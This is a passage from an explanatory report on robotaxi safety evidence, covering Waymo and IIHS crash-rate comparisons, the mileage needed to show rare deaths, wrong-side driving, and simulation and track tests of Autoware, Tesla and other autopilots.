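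Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, such as a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones (0.23 to 0.46 times as large). The share of single-vehicle crashes was also smaller, at 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share. In rear-end crashes, automated cars ran into another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle ran into them. For human drivers as a whole, the ratio is one to one, because every such crash has one striking vehicle and one struck vehicle.

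These are shares of crashes, so they can't show whether robotaxis crash more or less often. They also depend on how accurately the model classified the text. Its crash types matched the form's coded fields 74% of the time, and those fields can't directly confirm which crashes involved turning across a path. The model's classifications also tended to follow the companies' framing. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated car had struck the other party, but the model classified only seven that way. Jang therefore used the coded fields for the rear-end result. The companies' framing may also influence people who read the same narratives.

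Tow-away records can also be a misleading measure of crash severity, because operators often tow an automated car that can't resume driving itself, however light the damage. Only the automated car was towed in 791 crashes, compared with 159 in which the other party's vehicle was towed.

An earlier study, Jang, Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), had less favourable results for turns. It matched 2,100 crashes of automated and driver-assisted cars with 35,113 human crashes, and found that crashes in turning conditions were 1.98 times as frequent for the automated group. That group included cars with a human at the wheel, so the figure is weak evidence about robotaxis.

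None of this isolates wrong-side driving. Jang's scheme has a category for head-on crashes, but the category doesn't show which car was in the wrong lane. The list of movements before a crash includes passing and changing lanes but not travelling in an opposing lane.

### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

Calculating a crash rate requires mileage data, and Waymo is the only large operator that publishes this data in detail. The analysis on its safety site runs through June 2026 and covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

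Waymo starts with its own reports to NHTSA and groups the crashes by outcome: any reported injury, an airbag deployment, or a serious injury or death. It counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including people outside its car, regardless of fault. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, because police databases would not list such a car either. This keeps the Waymo and human data consistent, but if a driver swerved off the road to avoid a wrong-way Waymo, the crash would not count.

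To estimate how often human drivers crash, Waymo uses police-reported crashes and total mileage from the counties where it operates, including only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a collision between two human-driven cars is one crash but involves two drivers. In 2022, Americans had about 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a robotaxi with the lower number would make it look much worse than it is.

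Waymo then adjusts for where in each city its cars drive. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs. If a robotaxi fleet does 80% of its driving downtown, the right benchmark is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.2 crashes per million miles, even if the citywide average is only three. These figures are invented, but the real adjustment works the same way, with much smaller areas.

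Waymo's last correction raises the human injury crash rate, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. This brings the benchmark to 3.77 crashes per million miles, against 0.67 for Waymo. Without the correction, the benchmark would be about 3.77 × 0.68 = 2.56, and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag deployments, and the reduction there is also 82%.

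Waymo's crash reports may also have a small gap. The company writes that the federal order requires reports of every crash with an alleged injury, but the amended wording does not quite say that. If another car bumps a Waymo from behind, causes under $1,000 of damage and leaves a passenger with a sore neck but no trip to hospital, none of the criteria seems to apply. Most of the 271.3 million miles came after the amendment, but any missing cases probably don't matter much. Waymo must still report airbag crashes, however minor the other damage, and the estimated reductions in injury crashes and airbag crashes have stayed close together. Understanding AI reported them as 80% and 79% on data through June 2025.

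### Results for pedestrians, cyclists and intersections

Waymo estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes over 271.3 million miles than average human drivers would have had, and 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death.

| Crash type | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury, vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury, pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
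| Injury, cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury, motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Injury, front to rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Airbag deployment, head-on | 13 | 9 | Not statistically significant |

The uncertainty in each row comes mainly from the small number of Waymo crashes. Waymo had nine cyclist crashes, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 17 for the underlying number. That range is 74% to 94% below the 65 expected, a gap too large for chance to plausibly explain.

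For head-on crashes, the same interval of 4 to 17 includes the 13 expected, so the data are compatible with a substantial reduction, no difference or a modest increase. Head-on crashes are the type that driving in an opposing lane would be most likely to cause, and the only type in the table for which Waymo has not shown an improvement. Human drivers also cross the line and hit oncoming robotaxis, so the nine crashes are not evidence that Waymo's cars were on the wrong side. Waymo publishes the report numbers, so a researcher could look up all nine and check which vehicle was on the wrong side, as far as the redactions allow.

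The reductions also vary by city, from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco, mostly because the human benchmarks differ. Waymo's injury rate ranges only from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles across the five areas, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco.

The latest peer-reviewed paper that Waymo cites for its method, published in 2025 by Waymo's Kusano and colleagues, used the same approach and covered 56.7 million miles. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*, the paper found 96% fewer intersection crashes, 92% fewer pedestrian crashes and 82% fewer crashes with cyclists and with motorcyclists. The results have hardly changed as the mileage has grown almost fivefold.

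### A check from outside the company

To account for unreported crashes, Teoh and colleagues read the narratives of robotaxi crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, rather than raising the count of human drivers' crashes. When at least two of the three researchers agreed on a case, that decided it, and they settled the rest by discussion. They judged 22% of 736 crashes to be reportable or possibly reportable.

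That left driverless Waymos with 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. This was 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas and years. Waymos rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often. The authors say their crash types agree with those in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026), an NHTSA analysis of 1,493 crashes.

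The estimates for types of crash with few cases are much less certain. Waymos crashed with cyclists at 1.19 times the human rate, but this figure is based on three crashes and has a confidence interval of 0.38 to 3.69. The ratio for head-on crashes was 0.45, also based on three crashes, with an interval of 0.14 to 1.38. The paper reports five possibly reportable head-on crashes across all companies, including cars with a supervising driver, and does not judge the automated car to be the main contributor in any of them. This is the most direct evidence available that wrong-side driving by robotaxis was not causing serious head-on crashes up to the end of 2024.

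How far Waymo's injury crash rate falls below the human rate in San Francisco depends heavily on the benchmark. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate there at about 1.3 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo uses 6.71. Part of the difference comes from Waymo's correction for unreported injuries. Much of the rest is probably geography, because the IIHS area includes Oakland and other surrounding places, whereas Waymo weights its benchmark towards the streets its cars use most. Waymo's rate of 0.67 would be about half the human rate using the 1.3 benchmark and about a tenth using Waymo's own.

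This check is only partly independent. IIHS researchers did their own coding, but Waymo supplied the mileage and the narratives.

### Objections and replies

About half of the Waymos in the IIHS sample were empty when they crashed, so there was nobody inside to injure. Jang estimates that this accounts for about 42% of the difference in how often crashes of automated and human-driven cars cause injury. Waymo replies that it also counts injuries to people outside its cars, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard. The airbag argument is convincing because airbag deployments fell by the same amount as injuries. If empty seats explained most of the result, the reduction in airbag deployments should be much smaller.

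The human average also includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo says it wants to measure its effect on traffic as it is, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Both points are fair, but they leave open how a robotaxi compares with a careful driver. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the IIHS announcement of its study, quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, who called the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". According to the study, having a lower crash rate than humans does not make a deployment "safe".

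Newer human-driven cars are a tougher standard than human-driven cars overall. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Property-damage claims were 88% lower than for drivers overall and 86% lower than for recent models, and injury claims were 92% and 90% lower, respectively. Liability claims also reflect fault to some degree, whereas Waymo's crash comparison ignores it. Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, reports that NAMIC, a trade association of insurers, still wants credible data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of claims before its members price automated miles differently.

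Outsiders can partly check Waymo's figures, which some critics object to because Waymo's employees produce them. Waymo offers downloads of its crash identifiers, mileage and benchmark data, and anyone can match the crashes with NHTSA's records. Outsiders cannot check the mileage. 快科技's *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026), a Chinese report based on an Electrek article, goes too far when it calls the figures impossible to verify independently.

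The same report highlights that a higher share of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark (41%, against 27% for humans). Teoh and colleagues warn against treating such shares as measures of risk. A taxi fleet that works late will have a larger share of its crashes at night even if it drives equally well at all hours.

Differences in the roads driven are a more serious limitation. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or lower, compared with 8% of human crashes, and the study had no data on how many miles each group drove at each limit. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways because the company has too few miles there, so the failures behind its 2026 freeway recalls hardly affect the 82% figure. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts think the restriction to pre-mapped urban roads also limits what the data show.

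### Tesla and Zoox

Nobody can make a similar comparison for Tesla or Zoox from public data. The United States does not require companies nationally to report automated mileage, and Teoh and colleagues write that companies other than Waymo release little or no mileage data.

Their sample includes 53 Zoox crashes, ten of which they judged possibly reportable to the police. The records do not list any of these as driverless, so even with Zoox's mileage, a crash rate would describe test cars with a person on board. Tesla was not in the IIHS data. According to 快科技, its cars had covered only 380,000 miles without a driver by late July 2026, less than Waymo drives in a day. Tesla's earlier service had a safety monitor in the car, so a low crash rate there would reflect the monitor's work as well as the software's.

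Companies also fill in the form differently, which makes their reports harder to compare. When a car has no driver, Waymo enters "none" as the type of operator, whereas Cruise entered "remote". Jang found that a researcher who selected only "none" for 2021 to 2024 would get 455 Waymo incidents and one from all other companies combined, and might assume the result represented the whole industry.

Waymo's results don't show how other companies' cars perform. Teoh and colleagues judged that 35% of Cruise's reported crashes might have been reportable to the police, compared with 18% of Waymo's. This is a good reason to expect companies to differ, but it doesn't prove that Cruise's cars were more dangerous, because it doesn't account for how many miles each company drove.

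### How many miles it takes to show that deaths are rare

Injury crashes are common enough for a comparison, but deaths are much rarer. If deaths occur at a constant rate *r* per mile, the probability of none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*). The 95% upper limit on *r* is the rate at which this probability is 5%. Setting e^(−*rn*) = 0.05 gives *rn* = ln 20 ≈ 3, so the limit is about 3/*n* deaths per mile.

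To show that its death rate is below 1.2 per 100 million miles, a fleet needs to drive 3 ÷ (1.2 ÷ 100 million) = 250 million miles without a death. The 1.2 figure is illustrative, but it falls within the range of 1.1 to 1.4 that *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives for American drivers since 2014. With one death, the limit rises to about 4.74/*n* and the fleet needs 395 million miles. With two, it needs about 525 million.

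Waymo has now driven more than 250 million miles, but the 250 million figure applies only if there were no deaths. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result. The benchmark is also debatable. In the IIHS data, human drivers on city streets were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, which is higher than the national death rate partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash. Against that benchmark, about 136 million miles without being in a fatal crash would be enough.

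Software changes make this harder. Waymo's total grew by about 50 million miles between March and June 2026. At that pace, 250 million miles would take about 15 months. The company will update its software many times during that period, so the result will cover a mixture of versions.

Tesla's 380,000 miles are too few to establish much under the same rule. Even with no injury crashes, the upper limit would be 3 ÷ 0.38 ≈ 7.9 per million miles, about twice the human rate in Waymo's cities.

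### Why few crashes and many visible errors can go together

Suppose a robotaxi fleet wrongly drives in an opposing lane once every 100,000 miles. In 100 million miles, it makes 1,000 such errors. If nine in ten happen when no car is coming, 100 happen in front of an oncoming car. If the oncoming driver stops or steers clear in 99 of those, one ends in a collision.

Waymo has about 67 injury crashes per 100 million miles, compared with 377 for its human benchmark. No company publishes how often its cars drive on the wrong side of the road, so suppose it happens once every 100,000 miles and causes one injury crash per 100 million miles. That extra crash would barely change Waymo's total. If the error were ten times as common and caused ten injury crashes, the total would be 77, still about 80% below the benchmark. Yet the fleet drives roughly four million miles a week, so even the lower error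 rate would mean 40 wrong-side drives every week, enough for bystanders to film them regularly.

When another driver brakes hard or pulls over for a wrong-way robotaxi, they prevent a crash that would have counted against the robotaxi. The crash statistics are accurate, but they measure how the robotaxi and the people around it perform together.

Nearly half of the 841 injury crashes that Waymo estimates it avoided would have been collisions between vehicles at intersections. Many human drivers crash there because they are impatient, distracted or late to notice another car, so a robotaxi's faster reactions help. They help little when a queue blocks a left turn and the software chooses the wrong way round it, so a fleet that handles common situations much better than people do can still be worse than them in uncommon ones like this.

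An average over all miles almost completely hides how robotaxis perform in rare situations, so a fleet could be dangerous beside roadworks and still have an excellent overall record. If confusing road layouts made up one mile in a thousand, and robotaxis had injury crashes there at ten times the average human rate, or 37.7 per million miles, those miles would add only 0.04 to an overall rate of 0.67.

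### The rates that are missing

A comparison of wrong-side driving would need a definition that works for people and software alike. One option is to count every time that most of a vehicle is in an opposing lane for more than two seconds without an obstruction to pass. A company could then publish, by city and quarter:

- the number of these events and the miles driven on two-way streets;
- how long each lasted, and whether an oncoming vehicle was within, say, 100 m;
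- how often another road user had to brake or steer to avoid the car;
- how often the cars faced the situations that lead to the error, such as blocked left turns and roadworks.

Without the last item, a taxi fleet that spends its day turning across busy streets might look worse than commuters who mostly drive straight.

Data on human drivers is harder to get. Police records mostly cover crashes, so they would leave out a human driver's harmless wrong turn, just as NHTSA's records leave out a robotaxi's. Researchers have put cameras and sensors in ordinary people's cars, but access to that data is limited. If humans make the error once in 100,000 miles, a million recorded miles would contain about ten cases, with a confidence interval from roughly 5 to 18. That sample would be large enough to detect a tenfold difference between humans and robotaxis, but not a difference of 20%.

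Robotaxis could supply much more data, because their sensors also record the human drivers around them. Waymo could apply the same definition to its own cars and to every car they pass, on the same streets at the same hours. An outside reviewer would need to check a sample, since Waymo would be judging both its own cars and the drivers they are compared with.

Some of the data needed to calculate a rate of wrong-side driving is already public. Waymo publishes the miles its cars drive in fine geographic detail, but doesn't publish a count of wrong-side driving. Zoox reported 62 unnecessary lane crossings in its recall filing without giving the number of miles over which they occurred.

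## Tests in simulation and on closed tracks

Public crash data seldom show how often robotaxis handle blocked turns or oncoming cars well. In a simulator or on a closed track, a tester can repeat a situation 50 times, changing one distance at a time, and count the failures. Robotaxi companies run such tests but publish little about them, and no outside group appears to have published a systematic test of a commercial robotaxi. The most detailed independent results are for open-source software.

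### Fourteen driving skills

A University of Michigan team tested Autoware.Universe, a free automated driving system that many researchers use. Autoware is not a commercial robotaxi system, and the team acknowledges that it may not drive as well as Waymo's. The results show what a good test can find, but they can't be used to estimate how often a Waymo or a Zoox would fail.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets out the method. The testers treat the software as a black box. They control the other road users and record what the car does, without looking at its code. The first half of the assessment resembles a driving-licence test and covers 14 skills, such as following another car, turning left across traffic and stopping for a pedestrian.

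The team used recordings of human driving to choose the cases for most skills. For a car cutting in, it extracted 11,701 real examples from a public dataset. It defined each case by the gap between the cars and the difference in their speeds when the other car begins to move over. The team then calculated how hard the tested car would have to brake to avoid a collision. It left out trivial cases, which need less than 0.27 m/s² of braking, and impossible ones, which need more than 7.06 m/s². It sampled the rest more densely as they got harder.

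This makes the test fairer, because the software doesn't fail for hitting a car that no driver could have avoided, or build up a good score from hundreds of cases that required no action.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Autoware passed 6 of 14 skills. The team ran each of the 783 test cases three times because the software does not always respond the same way. A collision in any run failed the case, and one failed case failed the skill.

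| Skill | Cases | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk | 33 | 79% |
| Oncoming car entering Autoware's lane | 51 | 71% |
| Another car turning left across its path | 99 | 56% |
| Another car merging into a roundabout | 74 | 46% |
| Turning right | 37 | 32% |
| Entering a roundabout | 40 | 7% |
| Another car turning right across its path | 72 | 3% |
| Turning left across traffic | 91 | 3% |
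| The six skills it passed | 286 | 0% |

The pass rule is strict about collisions but lenient about everything else. Autoware failed the left turn because of seven collisions in 273 runs. It passed the car-following test even though it stayed at least 5.5 seconds behind the car in front, when a gap of one or two seconds is normal. When a stopped vehicle partly blocked its lane, Autoware stopped short in 168 runs and drove past in the other 84, once with only 24 cm to spare, and all of these runs counted as passes.

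This is a serious gap in testing for wrong-side driving, because a car that swung into the opposing lane to get around the stopped vehicle would have passed as long as it hit nothing. Only the traffic-light test checked whether the software obeyed a traffic law, and Liu and colleagues write that future versions should check more laws.

### An oncoming car and a crossing pedestrian

In the oncoming-car test, Autoware drives straight at 8.3 m/s (19 mph) and a car coming the other way leaves its own lane. This puts Autoware in the position of a driver who meets a wrong-way robotaxi.

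Autoware collided in 109 of 153 runs. Another 24 runs ended before the two cars met, so the collision rate was about 84% among the 129 runs in which they did meet. Autoware never steered away. It drifted sideways by at most 3.4 cm, and it slowed by more than 1 m/s in fewer than half of the collisions. The women who met a Waymo in their lane in Tempe avoided a crash by moving aside, which Autoware could not do.

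Autoware hit the pedestrian in 78 of 99 runs when the person crossed outside a crosswalk, but in none of 150 runs at a crosswalk. Perception errors can't explain the difference, because the team bypassed the perception software and gave Autoware the true position of every road user. At a crosswalk, Autoware began braking 0.6 to 1.5 seconds after the pedestrian started to cross. Outside a crosswalk, it took 1.0 to 3.1 seconds when it braked at all.

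At the test speed of 5 m/s, a hard stop takes less than 2 m, but each second of delay adds 5 m. The fault therefore probably lies in how Autoware predicts or plans for people who cross in unexpected places. Uber's test car had a related weakness in 2018 because its software made no allowance for jaywalking.

Autoware did no better in the cases that the team graded as easy than in the hard ones. It hit the pedestrian in 21 of 27 low-risk runs and 33 of 45 high-risk runs. In the high-risk runs without a collision, it had driven past before the pedestrian reached its path. The scoring counts those runs as successes, although the software did little to avoid a collision.

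### Making rare hazards common

The second half of the assessment estimates how often the software would crash in ordinary traffic. The team built a simulated copy of Mcity, the university's test town, with roundabouts, a main road and intersections with traffic lights. They then filled its streets with simulated drivers based on recordings of real ones. Each one occasionally overlooks a nearby vehicle, as people do. The simulated drivers crash 2.93 times per million miles, close to the rate of 3.00 in Michigan's crash data.

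At that rate a tester would have to simulate hundreds of thousands of miles to see one crash. To save time, the simulator works out at each moment which nearby vehicle is most likely to cause a collision, and makes its dangerous moves much more frequent. The team then corrects for this by giving each simulated lap a weight:

weight = natural probability of what happened ÷ boosted probability of what happened

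If the simulator boosts several moves during one lap, the team multiplies their ratios together.

Suppose that on one lap in 10,000, another driver runs a red light in front of the tested car. The simulator raises this to one lap in ten. In 1,000 laps, about 100 drivers run the light, and the tested car crashes in 20 of those cases. To correct for the raised rate, the tester weights each crash by (1 ÷ 10,000) ÷ (1 ÷ 10) = 0.001. The estimated crash rate is therefore 20 × 0.001 ÷ 1,000 = 0.00002 per lap, or one crash in 50,000 laps. At the original rate, the tester would need about a million laps to see 20 such crashes.

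A crash on a lap without a red-light runner has a weight of 0.9999 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.11. It counts slightly more than once because the boosted simulator produces too few ordinary laps.

The correction is accurate only if the natural probability is. If real drivers run that light on two laps in 10,000, the same 20 simulated crashes imply twice the crash rate. Liu and colleagues call the estimate unbiased, which is true for the simulated traffic but holds for real streets only if the simulated drivers make mistakes as often as real ones do.

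After about 3,500 laps, Autoware's estimated crash rate was one every 332 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate of one every 333,000 miles. Errors in the traffic model are very unlikely to explain a gap that large. They would matter a lot for a system that drives about as well as a person. If the simulated drivers were 30% too reckless, a system that was better than a human could easily look worse.

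The laps also exposed faults that had not appeared in the tests of the 14 skills. In a small roundabout, another car edged slightly into Autoware's way, and Autoware replanned its path and got stuck. This happened only when the two cars were in a particular position. The team reported the fault to Autoware's developers, who fixed it. At another junction, Autoware stopped during a left turn on a green light and blocked the traffic behind it. Its prediction software ignored traffic signals, so it had predicted that a car on the cross street would drive through a red light.

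### Ten track tests of a Tesla

The Michigan team also took two real cars to Mcity. One, a Lincoln running Autoware, drove on empty streets while a computer supplied virtual traffic. It had the same kinds of crashes as in the simulator, including one with a virtual car that ran a red light.

The other was a Tesla Model 3 with version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving. The team tested it on two of the skills that Autoware had failed in simulation: responding to a car turning left across its path and to a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk. A dummy car and a dummy child rode on low robotic platforms that a vehicle can drive over without damage. The Tesla approached at 20 mph and used only its own sensors. It passed all ten cases, five for each skill.

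This is a good result, and the Tesla's task was harder than Autoware's because it also had to detect the dummies. But even if the cases had been a random sample, ten passes would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 26% at 95% confidence. Autoware was tested on 132 cases covering the same two skills. The Tesla was also an ordinary customer's model with driver-assistance software, and the team did not test how it responds to an oncoming car in its lane. Liu and colleagues present the track work as a demonstration that outsiders can test a commercial car, and that seems the right reading.

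### Passing the hard case and failing the easy one

Testers tend to concentrate on difficult cases because they expect a car that passes those to manage easier ones. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) checked this assumption on eight open autopilots in simulation. Four (Apollo, Autoware, Carla and LGSVL) use separate modules, and four (InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive) are end-to-end AI systems.

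The researchers used four situations: merging at a yield sign, changing lanes, crossing an intersection with yield signs, and crossing one with traffic lights. In each, the tested car had lower priority than another car, which approached at the speed limit, and a third vehicle stood still on the far side. The researchers varied only how far away the other two vehicles were.

They first worked out which cases were possible. If the tested car needs two seconds to reach the crossing point and the other car is approaching at 15 m/s, the other car must be at least 30 m away. The tested car also needs enough room beyond the crossing point to brake behind the stationary vehicle. If the other car is 25 m away, the tested car should wait. At 31 m a confident driver could just manage to go, and at 45 m going is easier.

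The most common failure was to go when the car should have waited. At intersections with yield signs, seven of the autopilots did this in 47.5% to 71.5% of cases. The researchers deliberately chose cases close to the limit, so these are not everyday failure rates.

More worryingly, five of the eight systems failed easier cases after passing harder ones. Apollo did so in 3.9% of its lane-change cases. All four end-to-end systems did so in at least one situation, in 1.7% to 7.3% of cases. LGSVL's safety failures at traffic lights were more basic, occurring from all four starting positions the researchers tried, however far away the other vehicles were.

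Details that should make no difference also changed the outcome. LMDrive merged in front of a car 35 m away. When the researchers added a second car behind the first, at 45 m, LMDrive waited for both to pass, although the gap it had used before was still there.

Carla's autopilot did not always act the same way in the same situation. In one test it started at 5 m/s, sped up and crossed safely in front of the other car. The researchers then started a new test from partway through that manoeuvre, with the vehicles in the same positions and at the same speeds. This time the autopilot accelerated more gently, and the other car hit its vehicle.

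These findings also weaken the Michigan team's method. Its 95% confidence that a car has a skill depends on assuming that a car which passes one case will very probably pass similar ones, and that seems too optimistic for at least some autopilots. The remedy is to run many easy cases as well, though most will be uneventful. Several of the recorded wrong-side events began with something ordinary, such as a queue or a changing light, which a tester looking for extreme hazards might leave out.

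### Replaying a real event

Companies can also build a simulation from a recording of a real event. Engineers run the recording up to a chosen moment, give control to the software they want to test, and let the scene continue. They can also change the conditions. In the San Francisco unicycle case, for example, Waymo could put an oncoming car in the lane its robotaxi was using and check whether newer software returns to its own side sooner. This is called a counterfactual test because it estimates what would have happened if something had been different.

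In its best-known test of this kind, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017, and replaced a human driver with its own software. According to The Robot Report, the software avoided or reduced the severity of every crash except those in which another vehicle struck the Waymo vehicle from behind.

Beating drivers who had fatal crashes is a weak test, so Waymo also compared its software with an imaginary driver called NIEON (non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict). No real person is so consistently attentive. Waymo's engineers based NIEON's reaction times on recordings of sober drivers who were watching the road. According to slides by Victor (2021), NIEON also gets three attempts at each crash (braking, braking while steering left, and braking while steering right), and only the best result counts.

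NIEON prevented 62% of the Chandler crashes and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%, while Waymo's software prevented 75% and reduced the risk by 93%. According to Waymo (2022), the company has continued to use the comparison, alongside tests on tracks and public roads, to check new software releases.

### Who chooses the human driver

The result depends heavily on how the reference driver behaves, which Waymo decides. In the earlier example, the driver is travelling at 30 mph, first sees a hazard 25 m ahead and brakes at 7 m/s².

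| Reference driver's reaction time | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| 0.7 seconds | Stops in time |
| 1.0 second | 9 mph |
| 1.5 seconds | 24 mph |

Liu and colleagues use a reaction time of 0.7 seconds for a driver who expects to brake and 1.5 seconds for one who is surprised, so both ends of this range are reasonable. A robotaxi that hit the hazard at 15 mph would look much better or much worse than a human driver, depending on which reaction time the human is given.

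NIEON has another limitation that matters more for lane errors. It starts the conflict with the robotaxi's speed and position, an assumption that also favoured Waymo in its Santa Monica speed comparison. If the robotaxi is already in the opposing lane, NIEON starts there too. The comparison then measures which of them better avoids the oncoming car, not whether an attentive human would have been in that lane.

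*The NIEON Driver Benchmark and the Two-Sided Coin for AV safety*, a 2022 blog post, accepts that matching NIEON is a sensible goal but finds it unsurprising that Waymo beats the benchmark in scenarios the company knows it will run. It argues that computers react faster than people when they have interpreted the scene correctly. That seems right, so NIEON is a good test of reactions but a poor test of judgement. A robotaxi that has mistaken a queue for parked cars may still pull out around it, however quickly it reacts.

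Waymo has since addressed part of the problem. In June 2026 it introduced ReD (Reference Driver), a model it developed with the Dutch university TU Delft and published in Nature Communications. Waymo (2026) describes ReD as a careful, competent driver. The model builds on active inference, a theory in which people constantly predict what will happen next and act to keep events close to what they want and expect. According to *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026), the biggest change is that ReD can also reproduce how a person drives in the run-up to a crash. It could therefore slow down before a hazard appears, which NIEON can't do.

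Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, hopes the model will help the industry agree on a benchmark, according to Engadget's *Waymo made a virtual human driver to improve its robotaxis*. Publishing the method was a good start, because other researchers can now challenge its assumptions. It would be better still if an outside body chose the reference driver and the scenarios, and ran the comparison on software that Waymo had not tuned for that test.

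### Generating scenes that no car has recorded

Replays become less reliable once the software departs from the recorded drive. If the original car went straight and the new software steers left, the recorded camera images are from the wrong place. Other drivers may also need to respond differently. A closed-loop test, in which the car's actions change what happens next, has to produce new sensor data at every step.

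Some simulators rebuild a street in three dimensions from the recording and produce images from the car's new position. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) points out that these simulators are limited by what the original sensors captured and work poorly in unfamiliar or fast-changing scenes. NVIDIA instead uses a generative model that creates new sensor images as the car drives.

In February 2026, Waymo announced a generative simulator based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. Genie 3 learned from a much wider range of material than driving records. Waymo then trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images, according to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*. Simulated scenes include a tornado, an elephant on the road and flooded streets. A company spokeswoman told TTNews that the model lets Waymo explore situations its fleet has never encountered.

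One simulation in Waymo (2026) begins with a real encounter with a vehicle going the wrong way, then switches to generated images while the Waymo takes evasive action. This tests the Waymo's response to another vehicle's error. To test for its own lane errors, Waymo would need scenes that make its software more likely to cross the center line, such as a blocked left turn with an empty opposing lane beside it.

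Simulating a hazard also doesn't ensure that a car can handle it. About ten weeks after Waymo announced a simulator that could generate a flooded street, one of its cars slowed for real floodwater but did not stop. Waymo has not said whether it had tested the software in a similar simulated flood. If it had, the simulated water may not have resembled real water closely enough. A simulated scene can look convincing to a person but misrepresent how a laser pulse reflects off standing water.

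### Turning crash records into tests

Generative models can generate almost any scenario, so testers have to decide which ones are worth simulating. One way to choose is to use crash records, which describe situations that have already gone wrong at least once. Parashar and Fan built a system that turns NHTSA's crash records into simulated scenarios.

The researchers started with the 1,911 records whose narratives were readable. Their simulator could easily reproduce only vehicles that were going straight, turning left or turning right, which reduced the set to 235 crashes. Only nine of those happened in work zones, so a random sample would have included hardly any. The researchers instead sorted the crashes into 20 groups by road type, movement and narrative, and made one scenario from each group. Three of the 20 scenarios were in work zones.

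A language model did the conversion in three steps. It rewrote the narrative to fit what the simulator could do, turned the new version into speeds, positions and a road layout, and then adjusted the numbers to bring the vehicles closer together. The result matched the intended road type, movements and work-zone setting in 17 of the 20 scenarios.

The researchers used these scenarios to test a simple driving formula that mainly keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. It avoided head-on collisions on straight roads but often hit the cones in work zones. This suggests that the method can find a weakness with only 20 tests. It is not evidence about Waymo's trouble with cones, because the formula is far cruder than any robotaxi's software.

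The rewriting step needs checking, because when one group of records contained no useful description of a crash, the language model made up a plausible one. Such a scenario is acceptable for generating ideas, but it doesn't reconstruct a real event, and testers should label it as invented.

The method also misses cases that its source leaves out, including nearly all lane errors that end without a crash. Public videos, police notices and the 62 crossings that Zoox found in its own data would be better starting points for testing those errors.

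### What simulation misses

Simulated road users often drive worse than real ones. Li and colleagues cite a manual review of 192 crashes produced by AV-Fuzzer, a program that searches for dangerous situations. The reviewers blamed 151 of them on the simulated traffic rather than the tested car. Bad driving by simulated traffic can also distort leaderboard scores.

Some of Autoware's failures may have a similar explanation. In 34 of its 36 right-turn collisions, Autoware had stopped by the end of the test. A real driver might have braked or steered around it, but a simulated car following a fixed plan would not.

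Simulated drivers can also be too reliable at avoiding collisions. If they always brake for a car in their lane, a robotaxi can drive against traffic in the simulator without crashing. Testers should therefore record each time another driver has to brake or swerve, as well as each crash.

Simulations can also miss sensing errors. The Michigan team gave Autoware perfect information about the objects around it, so its simulations could not have revealed a car that overlooks a thin chain or mistakes queuing traffic for parked vehicles. A track test with real sensors can find such errors, but only with the few dummies and obstacles the tester has. Mcity's virtual traffic system can combine the two approaches by adding simulated cars to the images from a real car's camera, but the team has not yet published results from this use.

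The hardest hazards to test are those that nobody has thought to include. Random traffic helps, as the roundabout fault shows, because it combines familiar vehicles in ways that no engineer would have scripted. But it can only combine what is already in the simulator. A simulator without tow trucks, for example, will not produce a pickup being towed backwards at an angle across two lanes, however long it runs.

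## Benchmark scores and rare events

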